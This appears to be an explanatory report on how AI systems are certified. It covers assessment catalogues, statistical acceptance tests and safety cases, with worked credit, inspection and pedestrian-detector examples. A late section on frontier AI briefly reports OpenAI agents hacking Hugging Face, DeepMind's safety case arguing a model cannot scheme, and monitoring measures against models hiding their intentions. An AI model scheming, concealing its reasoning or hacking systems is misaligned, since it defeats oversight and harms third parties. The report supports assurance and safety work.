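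For reliability, the main risk is that the model approves people who cannot repay. Suppose a default costs the bank €3,000 on average and a repaid loan earns it €300. If *d* is the share of approved borrowers who default, the bank breaks even when 3,000*d* = 300(1 − *d*), so *d* is about 9%. The bank also has to cover its running costs, and it wants to keep people out of debts they cannot manage. It therefore sets the criterion that at most 5% of approved borrowers may default.

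On fairness, the bank worries that the model will wrongly refuse women more often than men. The catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness, some of which can conflict. The bank chooses one that compares how often the model refuses women and men who would have repaid. Its criterion is that the two rates may differ by at most three percentage points.

The limit of three points is harder to justify than the limit on defaults. The bank can show that its data would not support a much lower limit. In a test on about 9,000 borrowers who repaid, a model that treated women and men equally would still show a gap of more than 1.5 points about one time in twenty by chance. That explains why the limit is not one point, but the bank still has to argue separately that a gap of three points is fair.

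As evidence, the bank runs the model on 10,000 past loans that it did not use in training:

| What happened | Model would approve | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 7,680 | 1,520 |
| Borrower defaulted | 320 | 480 |

Of the 8,000 borrowers the model would approve, 320 (4%) defaulted, so the system meets the first criterion. Of the 9,200 who repaid, 4,000 were women and 5,200 were men. The model would have refused 800 of the women (20%) and 720 of the men (13.8%). The gap is 6.2 percentage points, so the system fails the second criterion.

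Besides these results, the bank must document in the file where the data came from, how it chose the test loans, and a process for repeating both tests during operation. It should also state that it knows the outcome only for people it lent to, so the test reveals little about the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away.

The entry for the unmet criterion might look like this:

- **Criterion:** the rates of wrongful refusal for women and men differ by at most three percentage points.
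- **Result:** 6.2 points, not met.
- **Evidence:** test report on 10,000 past loans.
- **Residual risk:** non-negligible. About one in five women who would repay does not get a loan.
- **Next step:** retrain the model and repeat both tests.

The bank might reply that it cannot close the gap without making the model less accurate. Poretschkin and colleagues use creditworthiness as an example of such conflicts. More information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less of it. A model that experts can interpret may perform worse than one they cannot. Giving employees a way to intervene may make the system easier to manipulate.

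So the bank has to show a conflict in this case. Suppose it tries *reweighing*, which gives some training examples more influence than others. The gap falls to 2.5 points, and the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 4% to 4.6%. The new model meets both criteria, so the original gap was avoidable. Under the catalogue's rules, the original model does not count as trustworthy.

If the default rate had risen to 7% instead, the bank would have had an argument for accepting a wider gap. An assessor would then have to weigh extra defaults against wrongful refusals of women, with both dimensions rated high, and the catalogue has no formula for doing so. Poretschkin and colleagues want each organisation to have an authority that confirms the outcome and takes responsibility for the remaining risk, which at least makes it clear who made the choice.

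### What later catalogues changed

The Fraunhofer procedure is a lot of work for a small company. MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the German government, produced a shorter one in November 2025 for systems below the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act. The standard is voluntary and mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. The German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies (VDE) developed it with Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany and two testing organisations, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, according to the VDE's press release *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The bank could not rely on the standard, because the AI Act generally treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

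Under the *MISSION KI* standard, according to the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a company describes its system and rates its protection needs as high, moderate or low. As in the Fraunhofer catalogue, the company always has to examine reliability, but it can leave out other values, wholly or partly, under defined conditions. For example, non-discrimination matters little for software that distributes electricity, but operators and regulators need to understand why the software sent power where it did.

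The six values resemble the Fraunhofer dimensions but divide the subject differently. Data quality, which Poretschkin and colleagues treat under reliability, is grouped with data protection. Fallback plans and general safety move to reliability, leaving a separate value to cover attacks specific to AI. Non-discrimination now includes accessibility and the participation of people with a stake in the system.

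The bigger change is in how the company shows that it has met a requirement. The standard breaks *values* down into *criteria*, then *indicators* and finally *observables*, which an assessor can check and grade from A to D. A is the strongest result, and D means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades depend on whether the company has analysed the problem, put measures in place and, where relevant, explicitly accepted the residual risk.

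Take an online shop that recommends products with the line "customers who bought this also bought". If only one customer has ever bought a certain rare book, the recommendations beside it may reveal what else that person bought, perhaps a pregnancy test. The shop therefore rates the need to protect personal data as high. Its route through the standard might look like this, though the wording of the last two levels is invented:

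| Level | For the product recommender |
|---|---|
| Value | Data quality, protection and management |
| Criterion | Protection of personal data |
| Indicator | Whether recommendations can reveal one customer's purchases |
| Observable | What the shop has done to prevent this, and how it has tested the result |

Suppose the shop would get a D for ignoring the problem and a C for only analysing it. It shows only recommendations based on at least 50 customers, which earns a B because nobody has tested whether the recommendations still reveal individual purchases. A high protection need requires an A, so the shop fails this criterion. It could get the A by trying to reconstruct individual purchases, fixing any leaks and documenting the outcome.

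The OECD entry leaves unclear whether the shop can make up for that B elsewhere, because it applies the pass rule to each criterion in one place and to each of the six values in another. Applying it to each criterion is safer. If the rule applied only to each value, good grades for data quality might offset weak protection of personal data.

A pass covers only the version that the company assessed. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, the developer modifies the system significantly, or outside conditions shift materially, for example through drift.

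The MISSION KI standard draws on three earlier documents. One is the Fraunhofer catalogue, which also starts from a protection needs analysis. Another is VDE SPEC 90012, which describes a system's trustworthiness through the same sequence of values, criteria, indicators and observables. According to VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, the specification is freely available, and Bosch, SAP, BASF, Siemens and the testing company TÜV SÜD collaborated on it. The idea of grades goes back further, to 2020, when the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed quality levels modelled on the energy labels of household appliances.

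The remaining source is AIC4, which BSI published in 2021 for auditing cloud-based AI services. It extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services, and covers robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias throughout a service's life cycle. Poretschkin and colleagues object that AIC4 neither specifies the requirements for these risks nor explains how to assess whether a particular system meets them. They made this criticism while presenting their own catalogue, but graded observables do address the problem they describe.

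BSI has since published a more specific catalogue for one industry. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is meant to help banks and insurers across the EU implement the AI Act. According to an announcement of the same title by the consultancy d-fine, the catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security, transparency, fairness, data quality and governance. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules, such as the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. BSI also has a separate catalogue for generative AI.

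This should save the bank in the example a lot of work. The Fraunhofer catalogue has to cover apple sorting as well as loan decisions, so it can offer only general lists of metrics. Financial firms have more in common, so a catalogue written for them can include suggested tests for a given requirement. According to d-fine, the project developed and validated the criteria with real use cases from the industry.

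### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that developers choose their own thresholds. If the bank had allowed a gap of seven points between women and men instead of three, the same model would have passed.

Defenders can answer that somebody has to choose every threshold, and that a committee's figure for all credit models would not be fairer just because it was uniform. The Fraunhofer procedure requires the bank to put its reasons in writing, where an assessor can challenge them. Poretschkin and colleagues add that independent experts can run their own tests, which gives more assurance than the developer's results alone.

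This is a good reply when a competent outsider reads the file, but it is much weaker when a company assesses itself, and under MISSION KI outside validation is optional. The procedure also calls for setting criteria before gathering evidence, but an assessor who receives only the finished file cannot tell whether the bank chose seven points before or after it saw the result of 6.2. Banks could easily solve this by giving the assessor their criteria before testing starts.

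Passes are also hard to compare when companies choose their own thresholds. VDE expects the MISSION KI standard to help public buyers compare products on uniform criteria. Buyers can see that two companies answered the same questions, but they would have to check the evidence behind the grades to learn that one tolerated twice as many errors as the other. Two assessors might also grade the same evidence differently.

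Another complaint is that the catalogues are too long. The Fraunhofer catalogue runs to more than 160 pages, and a company may spend more effort on the documentation than on the system. Poretschkin and colleagues reply that developers don't have to take every measure listed and can refer back to earlier entries, and that the protection needs analysis can remove whole dimensions. That analysis helps the maker of an apple sorter, who can probably skip fairness, but not the bank, whose model has no low rating and has to go through all 19 risk areas. This may be reasonable for a system that decides who gets a loan. For simpler systems, MISSION KI offers a shorter route and an open-source tool that guides companies through it.

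Poretschkin and colleagues warn that their lists of risks, though long, are not exhaustive and that developers must look for others. A team that fills in every entry and looks no further could miss the most serious hazard.

The last objection is that the MISSION KI standard, according to the OECD entry, does not quantify the residual risk; passing the assessment indicates that the documented measures appear appropriate for the protection needs. An A for the shop's data protection is therefore a judgement about its precautions, not an estimate of how likely someone is to discover a customer's purchases.

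For a product recommender, this seems an acceptable trade-off for a quick assessment. A small shop has little data for estimating such a probability, and a made-up figure would be worse than none. The Fraunhofer catalogue goes further. Its chapter on functional safety, for example, requires developers to set target values for possible damage, such as the number of people affected and the cost. But the final rating of each dimension is still a word like "negligible" or "acceptable". A regulator who allows at most one serious accident in a given number of hours cannot tell from that word whether the system stays within the limit.

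## A fixed statistical acceptance test

People who favour a statistical acceptance test would reject any AI system whose developer had not shown, by measurement, that its error rate is within a regulator's limit, such as one wrong decision in a thousand. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) compares such tests to clinical trials. However good a drug company's laboratory is, the company still has to show that the medicine works in patients.

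The argument for this test starts from how unpredictable training is. Slight changes in a network's starting weights can produce a very different model. A model may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them. Nobody can predict these failures from the code or training data, so the only way to learn how often the finished model fails is to test it on a random sample of the cases it is meant for.

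Nessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. Training examples do not all influence a model equally, so a balanced training set does not guarantee balanced results. They would let developers select, alter or invent training data freely, and then test the finished model for discrimination.

They call the quality that such tests measure *functional trustworthiness*. Establishing it requires a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a valid test on independent random samples. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary. These requirements are stricter than those in the Fraunhofer catalogue, where Poretschkin and colleagues accept a detailed justification when a developer cannot quantify how well the data cover the application domain.

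### Who developed the test

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a September 2025 white paper by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method. Its 14 authors work for the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, its joint venture TRUSTIFAI, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. They include Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who also worked on the earlier white paper, so this one does not independently support it. TÜV AUSTRIA also sells a certificate based on the method.

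The group has worked on its audit catalogue since 2019 and first published it in a 2021 white paper, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* by Winter, Eder and colleagues. Schweighofer and colleagues write that TÜV AUSTRIA has since audited "several" AI systems in production, without giving a number or naming clients. A TÜV AUSTRIA press release (2025) mentions "many customer projects", some of which may not have been audits. The certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires. On its website, TÜV AUSTRIA limits the certificate to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

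The auditors list specific mistakes. One kind of system was meant for use across Europe, but its developers trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other developers had too few test cases to support their claims, or used image filters to imitate operating conditions they should have photographed.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), an independent paper from Berlin, also treats acceptance as a series of pass/fail trials against a required failure rate. Wiesbrock argues that nobody can repair a neural network one bug at a time, so a single failed test proves little and only the failure rate matters.

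### From a domain to a decision

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The developer first defines the domain by stating where and how people will use the system, what its inputs must be like, and how to draw a random case. Here, the domain could be parts made by one type of machine in Austria, with limits on part size, colour and camera resolution. The tester would then pick parts at random from everything those machines produce. The description should allow an informed outsider to collect a comparable sample.

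The rule for drawing test cases can change the result considerably. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while another with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the proportions of cats and dogs he gives for Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither measured what the customer wants to know. In its *Position Paper EU AI Act* (2023), TÜV AUSTRIA warns that different testing organisations could assess systems differently because representative data is not defined well enough.

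Next, the developer sets the minimum performance. In ordinary risk management, an assessor estimates how likely a failure is. Nessler and colleagues instead use the risk analysis to determine how likely a failure is allowed to be, and that figure becomes the requirement for the model. If a factory makes 10,000 parts a day and can tolerate ten wrong decisions a day, the maximum error rate is 0.1%.

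The tester fixes the rule for passing in advance but draws the test data only after training, because the data have to be new. The tester then assumes that the system is not good enough and accepts it only if the results make that assumption implausible. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5%, so the tested system fails. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, the probability drops to 3.2% and the system passes.

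### How many cases it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each case and the cases are independent, it gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs enough cases that a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

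The system therefore has to handle 2,995 cases without a failure. Here, 95% confidence means that a system that misses the requirement will pass at most one time in twenty. The probability that a system that has passed meets the requirement may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad systems developers submit.

If some cases fail, the tester looks for the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. With five failures in 3,000 cases, the observed rate is 0.17%. If the true rate were about 0.35%, such a sample would contain five or fewer failures only 5% of the time, so 0.35% is the upper bound. The system would therefore fail a test with a limit of 0.3%, even though its observed rate is little more than half that limit.

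A test that permits no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, would still make at least one mistake in 2,995 cases about a quarter of the time. If the tester instead collects just over 10,500 cases, three and a half times as many, and permits five failures, this system will almost always pass, while an inadequate one still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

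The test cases also have to be independent. SMIRK's internal test set contained many images but only two different human figures. If the detector has trouble with a certain kind of coat and neither figure wears one, testing on thousands of these images will not reveal the problem.

For very rare failures, the numbers become impractical:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free cases needed at 95% confidence |
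|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and one in a million is fatal. It would kill someone about once a day, yet a test with 2,995 cases would miss the problem 99.7% of the time. To rule out a failure rate that high, someone would have to check three million cases. At ten seconds each, that would take about five years of full-time work. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million would take about 500 years. A changed model would need a new test. Choosing dangerous cases helps if the tester knows which kinds of cases are dangerous, but testers can find a failure that nobody has thought of only by chance.

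### Several groups and several versions

Most systems must meet more than one requirement. Suppose the tester checks the 0.1% limit separately in ten groups, each with a 5% risk of a false pass. If the system is barely inadequate in all ten, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each group. The tester then needs ln 0.005 / ln 0.999, or 5,296 failure-free cases per group, and 52,960 in total.

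Schweighofer and colleagues want this overall risk controlled whenever a system has several requirements. That is stricter than necessary for a single decision to accept or reject. If the system must pass in all ten groups, a system with a bad group has at most a 5% chance of being accepted even without the correction, because that group must pass too. The correction is needed if the certificate makes a separate claim about each group, or if the developer may drop the groups that fail and certify the rest.

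A test result holds only for the model version tested, so each update needs a new test. Repeated testing gives inadequate versions more chances to pass. A developer who submits 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of getting at least one certified.

To prevent this, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the *fallback procedure*, in which the versions share one risk budget. With a total of 5% for five versions, the first gets 1%, which raises the required number of failure-free cases from 2,995 to 4,603. If the first version passes, its 1% carries over and the second gets 2%, but if it fails, the second gets only its own 1%. Developers who pass regularly therefore have an easier test next time. They describe their work on updates as ongoing research.

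### Leaked and reused test data

None of these calculations hold if information about the test cases has reached the model during development. Such *data leakage* makes results look better than they are. Nessler and colleagues count even engineers' memories of the test data as a leak.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which Rajpurkar presented a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The data set had 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients. The first version of the work randomly assigned 80% of the images to the training set and the rest to the validation set. With this kind of split, a patient with four images has about a 59% chance of appearing in both sets, so the model could recognise features of individual patients instead of signs of disease. Later versions kept each patient's images in the same set, and performance dropped, though Schweighofer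 and colleagues do not say by how much.

Leakage can also happen when a developer uses the whole data set to choose the most informative features or rescale the values before splitting it, because the test cases then influence the model's design. With data that follow a sequence, such as share prices, a random split lets the model train on data from later than the cases it is tested on.

Such errors are common in research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reviews from many fields that found leakage and related mistakes. The reviewers found problems in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and all 62 in a radiology review. The paper's table includes only reviews that found errors, so the reviews are not a random sample of science.

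Even when test data are kept separate, a model can do well on them for the wrong reason. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a model that identifies birds by their calls, with recordings of each species from a different source. If one source compresses its audio and another does not, the model may learn to recognise the file format. It would still do well on test recordings from the same sources. A tester would discover the problem by recording birds in the way the application domain prescribes.

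Reusing a test set has a similar effect to leakage, even if no model trains on it. In the earlier example, the minimum accuracy was 90% and the test had 200 cases. If a developer tries 20 models on the same cases, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90% and with independent errors, there is a 48% chance that at least one gets 188 or more right and appears to pass. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score is still likely to overstate that model's accuracy.

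Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, however carefully assembled. Researchers can use them to compare algorithms, but once a company's sales depend on the result, nobody can rule out that information about the test set will influence training. Even if a certifier kept the set secret, developers would learn a little about it from every verdict.

### What critics can object to

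Someone has to set the minimum, and this method, like the catalogues, has no formula for it. Nessler and colleagues call the task "most delicate". Schweighofer and colleagues start with the business case and legal obligations, then adjust the figures after a risk analysis. They would also base the permitted chance of a false pass on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear, which is odd, because a wrong decision usually affects other people.

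The reply is that a minimum set beforehand can at least be challenged, and that the bank in the previous section could not have relaxed its fairness limit after seeing the result. Nessler and colleagues also want every user to be able to see the domain definition, the minimum requirements and the results. A buyer could then see that one product had passed at 1% and another at 0.1%. But the method does not prevent the bank from choosing a lax limit at the start.

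The work of labelling data is a more practical problem. If a radiologist needs five minutes to label an X-ray, labelling 2,995 takes about 250 hours, and the next version of the model needs a new set. In drug development, finding the right answer may require a laboratory experiment, which is often what the AI system was meant to replace.

Nessler and colleagues answer that many applications inevitably require a large testing effort. Testers can reduce it by drawing more cases from critical regions and correcting for this in the calculation, or by using some synthetic data, but they have to justify either step mathematically. In the paint example, a fifth of the parts are red and the rest are blue. A random sample would need about 15,000 parts to include 2,995 red ones, so picking red parts on purpose takes much less work.

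Many tasks also lack a single right answer. For chatbots, Nessler and colleagues propose checking responses to typical first prompts for problems such as factual errors or discrimination. The tester only has to decide whether each response is satisfactory. They don't extend this to whole conversations, because a user who keeps rephrasing a question is searching for a particular output, and a random sample gives little evidence of what that user will find.

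Even for first prompts, grading errors limit what a test can show. Suppose graders wrongly reject one good response in 200. A perfect chatbot would then appear to fail about 15 times in 2,995 cases, so nobody could show that it meets a limit of 0.1%. Wrong labels limit any other test in the same way.

Finally, a good average can hide serious errors. The paint inspection system could reach an accuracy of 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Nessler and colleagues would set separate metrics and minimums for each risk. This solves the problem for red parts and any other group that someone has listed. It also works for grave errors if they are frequent enough to measure. For a fatal error that may occur once in a million cases, a separate minimum would again require a test with three million cases.

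Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random samples do not cover deliberate attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle the risks of an AI system. Their auditors also examine how the developers collected data, trained the model, designed the user interface and planned the monitoring. The white paper does not explain how an auditor should weigh these findings against a measured error rate.

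## An argued safety case

Suppose an auditor finds that a detector misses few pedestrians, that its developers chose the test images carelessly, and that a radar compensates for some of the detector's mistakes. A statistical acceptance test covers only the first finding. Safety engineers combine all three in a safety case, where the developer makes a claim about the system, argues for it and supplies the evidence. A reviewer then tries to refute the case.

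*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the use of safety cases back six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and car industries. The US Food and Drug Administration also recommends safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body.

The main reason for this approach is that a test result shows a system is safe only if other assumptions hold. Borg and colleagues measured a miss rate of 0.31% on 61,845 simulated images. To conclude from this that the car is safe, one must also assume that the images resemble the road, that the limit of 7% is strict enough, that the car runs the tested model, and that the brakes respond in time. Any of these assumptions could be false without changing the test result. A developer who publishes only the result still relies on them but doesn't state them for critics to examine.

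A safety case may also support claims about failures too rare to measure. A developer can combine weaker evidence, such as a low top speed, a second sensor and tests in the hardest scenes, instead of having people label images for 500 years. The developer then has to show that the two sensors don't fail together, which can be just as hard.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight". "The detector is robust" is too vague to check. Evidence can be a test report, a design document or a mathematical analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers can easily forget the argument, because a good test result looks convincing without it.

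Most safety cases are too long to follow as plain text, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York developed the *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) for this purpose in the 1990s. A rectangle contains a goal, which is GSN's term for a claim. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how the author has divided a goal into smaller ones. A circle refers to a piece of evidence, called a solution. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows lead down from each goal to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

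Another notation, *Claims, Arguments, Evidence* (CAE), has much the same content but gives the argument for each step its own box. In both notations, a reader can quickly see a claim with nothing beneath it. An arrow only shows that the author thinks one thing supports another, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it does.

### A small case for the pedestrian detector

A much shortened case for SMIRK's detector, with the results that Borg and colleagues reported, could look like this:

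| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector, with its check for unfamiliar images, is good enough for emergency braking |
| Context | A rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
| Assumption | The car needs to identify pedestrians only when the time to collision is under four seconds |
| Strategy | Argue separately about missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
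| Sub-claim 1 | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Evidence for 1 | A miss rate of 0.31% on the internal test data |
| Sub-claim 2 | The false alarm rate within 80 metres is at most 0.1% per image |
| Evidence for 2 | A rate of 0.012% with the check for unfamiliar images |
| Sub-claim 3 | The test data represent the pedestrians whom the car will meet |
| Evidence for 3 | A description of how the developers selected the human figures |

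Now a reviewer points out that the internal test data contain two adult figures and no child. Safety engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. It defeats sub-claim 3, although it does not show that the detector misses children. Without sub-claim 3, the 0.31% is only weak evidence about pedestrians in general. The top claim therefore lacks adequate support, even though both test results are correct and the evidence on ghost braking is unaffected.

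The developers could restrict the context to adults, but this would fix only the written argument, because children walk along rural roads too. They could run the detector on the verification data, but these include only one child figure, which is not enough to support a claim about all children. Adding many more child figures would be better. If the detector then missed them, the reviewer would have direct evidence against sub-claim 1.

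The strategy could also be wrong. It covers two hazards but omits the case where the detector finds the pedestrian too slowly.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's full safety case using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN template with its own claims and evidence. The process produces 34 documents and other artefacts.

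1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the trained component has to meet. A second sensor or an attentive driver can reduce what the component must achieve. The requirement does not yet mention a metric or a type of model. One example is that the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.
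2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into something that it can test on a model. In the guidance's example, no box that the model draws may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The team must also check that the new requirement still serves the original purpose.
3. **Data.** The team writes down what the data must contain, collects them, and checks them against that description.
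4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, test it on the internal test data and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the finished model against its safety requirements with the verification data, which it has kept away from the developers.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the system and test the two together. At this point they could discover that a more accurate detector is too slow.

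The stages depend on one another, so if verification fails, the team may need to go back to the data or even to the requirements. For example, if the detector misses children in stage 5, the team may have to change its description of the data in stage 3.

SMIRK's 7% limit and its justification belong in the second stage, but AMLAS gives no formula for justifying it. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input, which a team can take from an existing system, from standards, or from experts and users. They also assume that the requirements passed to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to show this, so even a perfect AMLAS case would not prove that the car is safe.

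### What the three car standards add

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car, such as a broken cable or a programming mistake, that stop a system from doing what its designers intended. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people can still avoid the harm. The combined rating determines how rigorously they have to develop and test the parts involved. The standard also requires a safety case.

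A detector can miss someone in fog without having a fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from insufficient performance of this kind and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They then try to make the known hazards less dangerous and to find the unknown ones before customers encounter them. Borg and colleagues followed both this standard and AMLAS.

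ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. (PAS stands for publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard.) It covers an AI component's requirements, data, development, testing and monitoring on the road, and the argument that connects them. None of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors.

### The KI-Absicherung project

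From 2019 to 2022, the German research project KI-Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") tried to develop a safety argument for pedestrian detection. Volkswagen led the project, with Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy leader, and the approximately two dozen partners included BMW, Bosch, Continental and several research institutes. The federal economics ministry partly funded the work.

The partners relied largely on computer-generated street scenes. The software places every person in a scene, so the labels are exact. Researchers could show a child in front of a moving car without endangering anyone. They could also vary one thing at a time, such as the light or how much of a person a parked car hides.

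The safety case started from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes in an image. Its developers designed countermeasures for these weaknesses and metrics to check whether they worked, then used the results as evidence in a structured argument. This gave car makers and suppliers an example of how to connect a laboratory measurement to a safety claim.

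The project did not produce a safety case for a car on sale. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenes, so the argument also needs to show that a detector that works on artificial pedestrians works on real ones. The partners studied the perception function rather than a complete car, so they could not establish how many missed detections the rest of the vehicle could compensate for.

### How the idea reached frontier AI

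In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to work out how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, might write safety cases. It considered full cases impossible for much more advanced models because too many of the methods such cases would rely on were still research problems. It therefore planned *sketches*, which spell out the argument and guess at evidence that nobody has yet.

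*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the main options for a safety case. A developer can argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the catastrophe or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause one.

AISI's *Safety Cases* series began in December 2024 with a template for the first kind of argument, applied to cyberattacks. AISI called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also cover matters such as the company's safety culture and staff training. Later publications dealt with keeping a possibly uncooperative model under control and with safeguards against misuse.

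In one safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the doubts that outside reviewers raised. The safety case's top claim was that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the evidence covered only harm from scheming during the company's internal use of the model. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other routes to harm. They also wanted one argument to require all of its branches to hold instead of just one.

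OpenAI went a step further on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, OpenAI writes, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the proposal would not yet require a full one. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match.

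According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model. They include these measures:

- Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that it does not learn to hide its intentions there.
- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitor should pause a run automatically if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous.

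The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also lists written dissents before a run, an account of residual risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He welcomes these measures but doubts that together they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. If thezvi is right, a developer could adopt every measure and still need to argue that they are enough.

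Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, sees a difficulty in the first step, where engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks. The boundary is fairly obvious for SMIRK, but an AI agent may use any service it can reach. OpenAI accordingly wants developers to attack even the internet caches that a model could touch during training.

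OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. This is still one company's policy, and although AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help with standards, the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

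### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

A team that has to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this objection to safety cases in 2011. She thought analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who look for hazards find more of them.

The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

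He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, accepted the work without reading the reports.

Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, shortened and renamed "risk cases". The Nimrod safety case also covered an aircraft that had been in service for decades, whereas an AMLAS team builds its case while the design can still be changed. But a company that has already spent a lot of money training a model has an incentive to believe that the model is safe.

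One remedy is to make the search for doubts part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, requires the team writing the case to look for defeaters systematically and record how it has answered each one. A reviewer of the pedestrian case could then see whether anyone had thought about children. But the record contains only doubts that somebody raised, and a team could fill it with easy ones.

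That makes outside reviewers important, as the DeepMind review showed. They also need a good reason to find faults. AISI notes that a red team's failed attack is reassuring only if the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but its involvement did not prevent the deaths of the Nimrod's crew.

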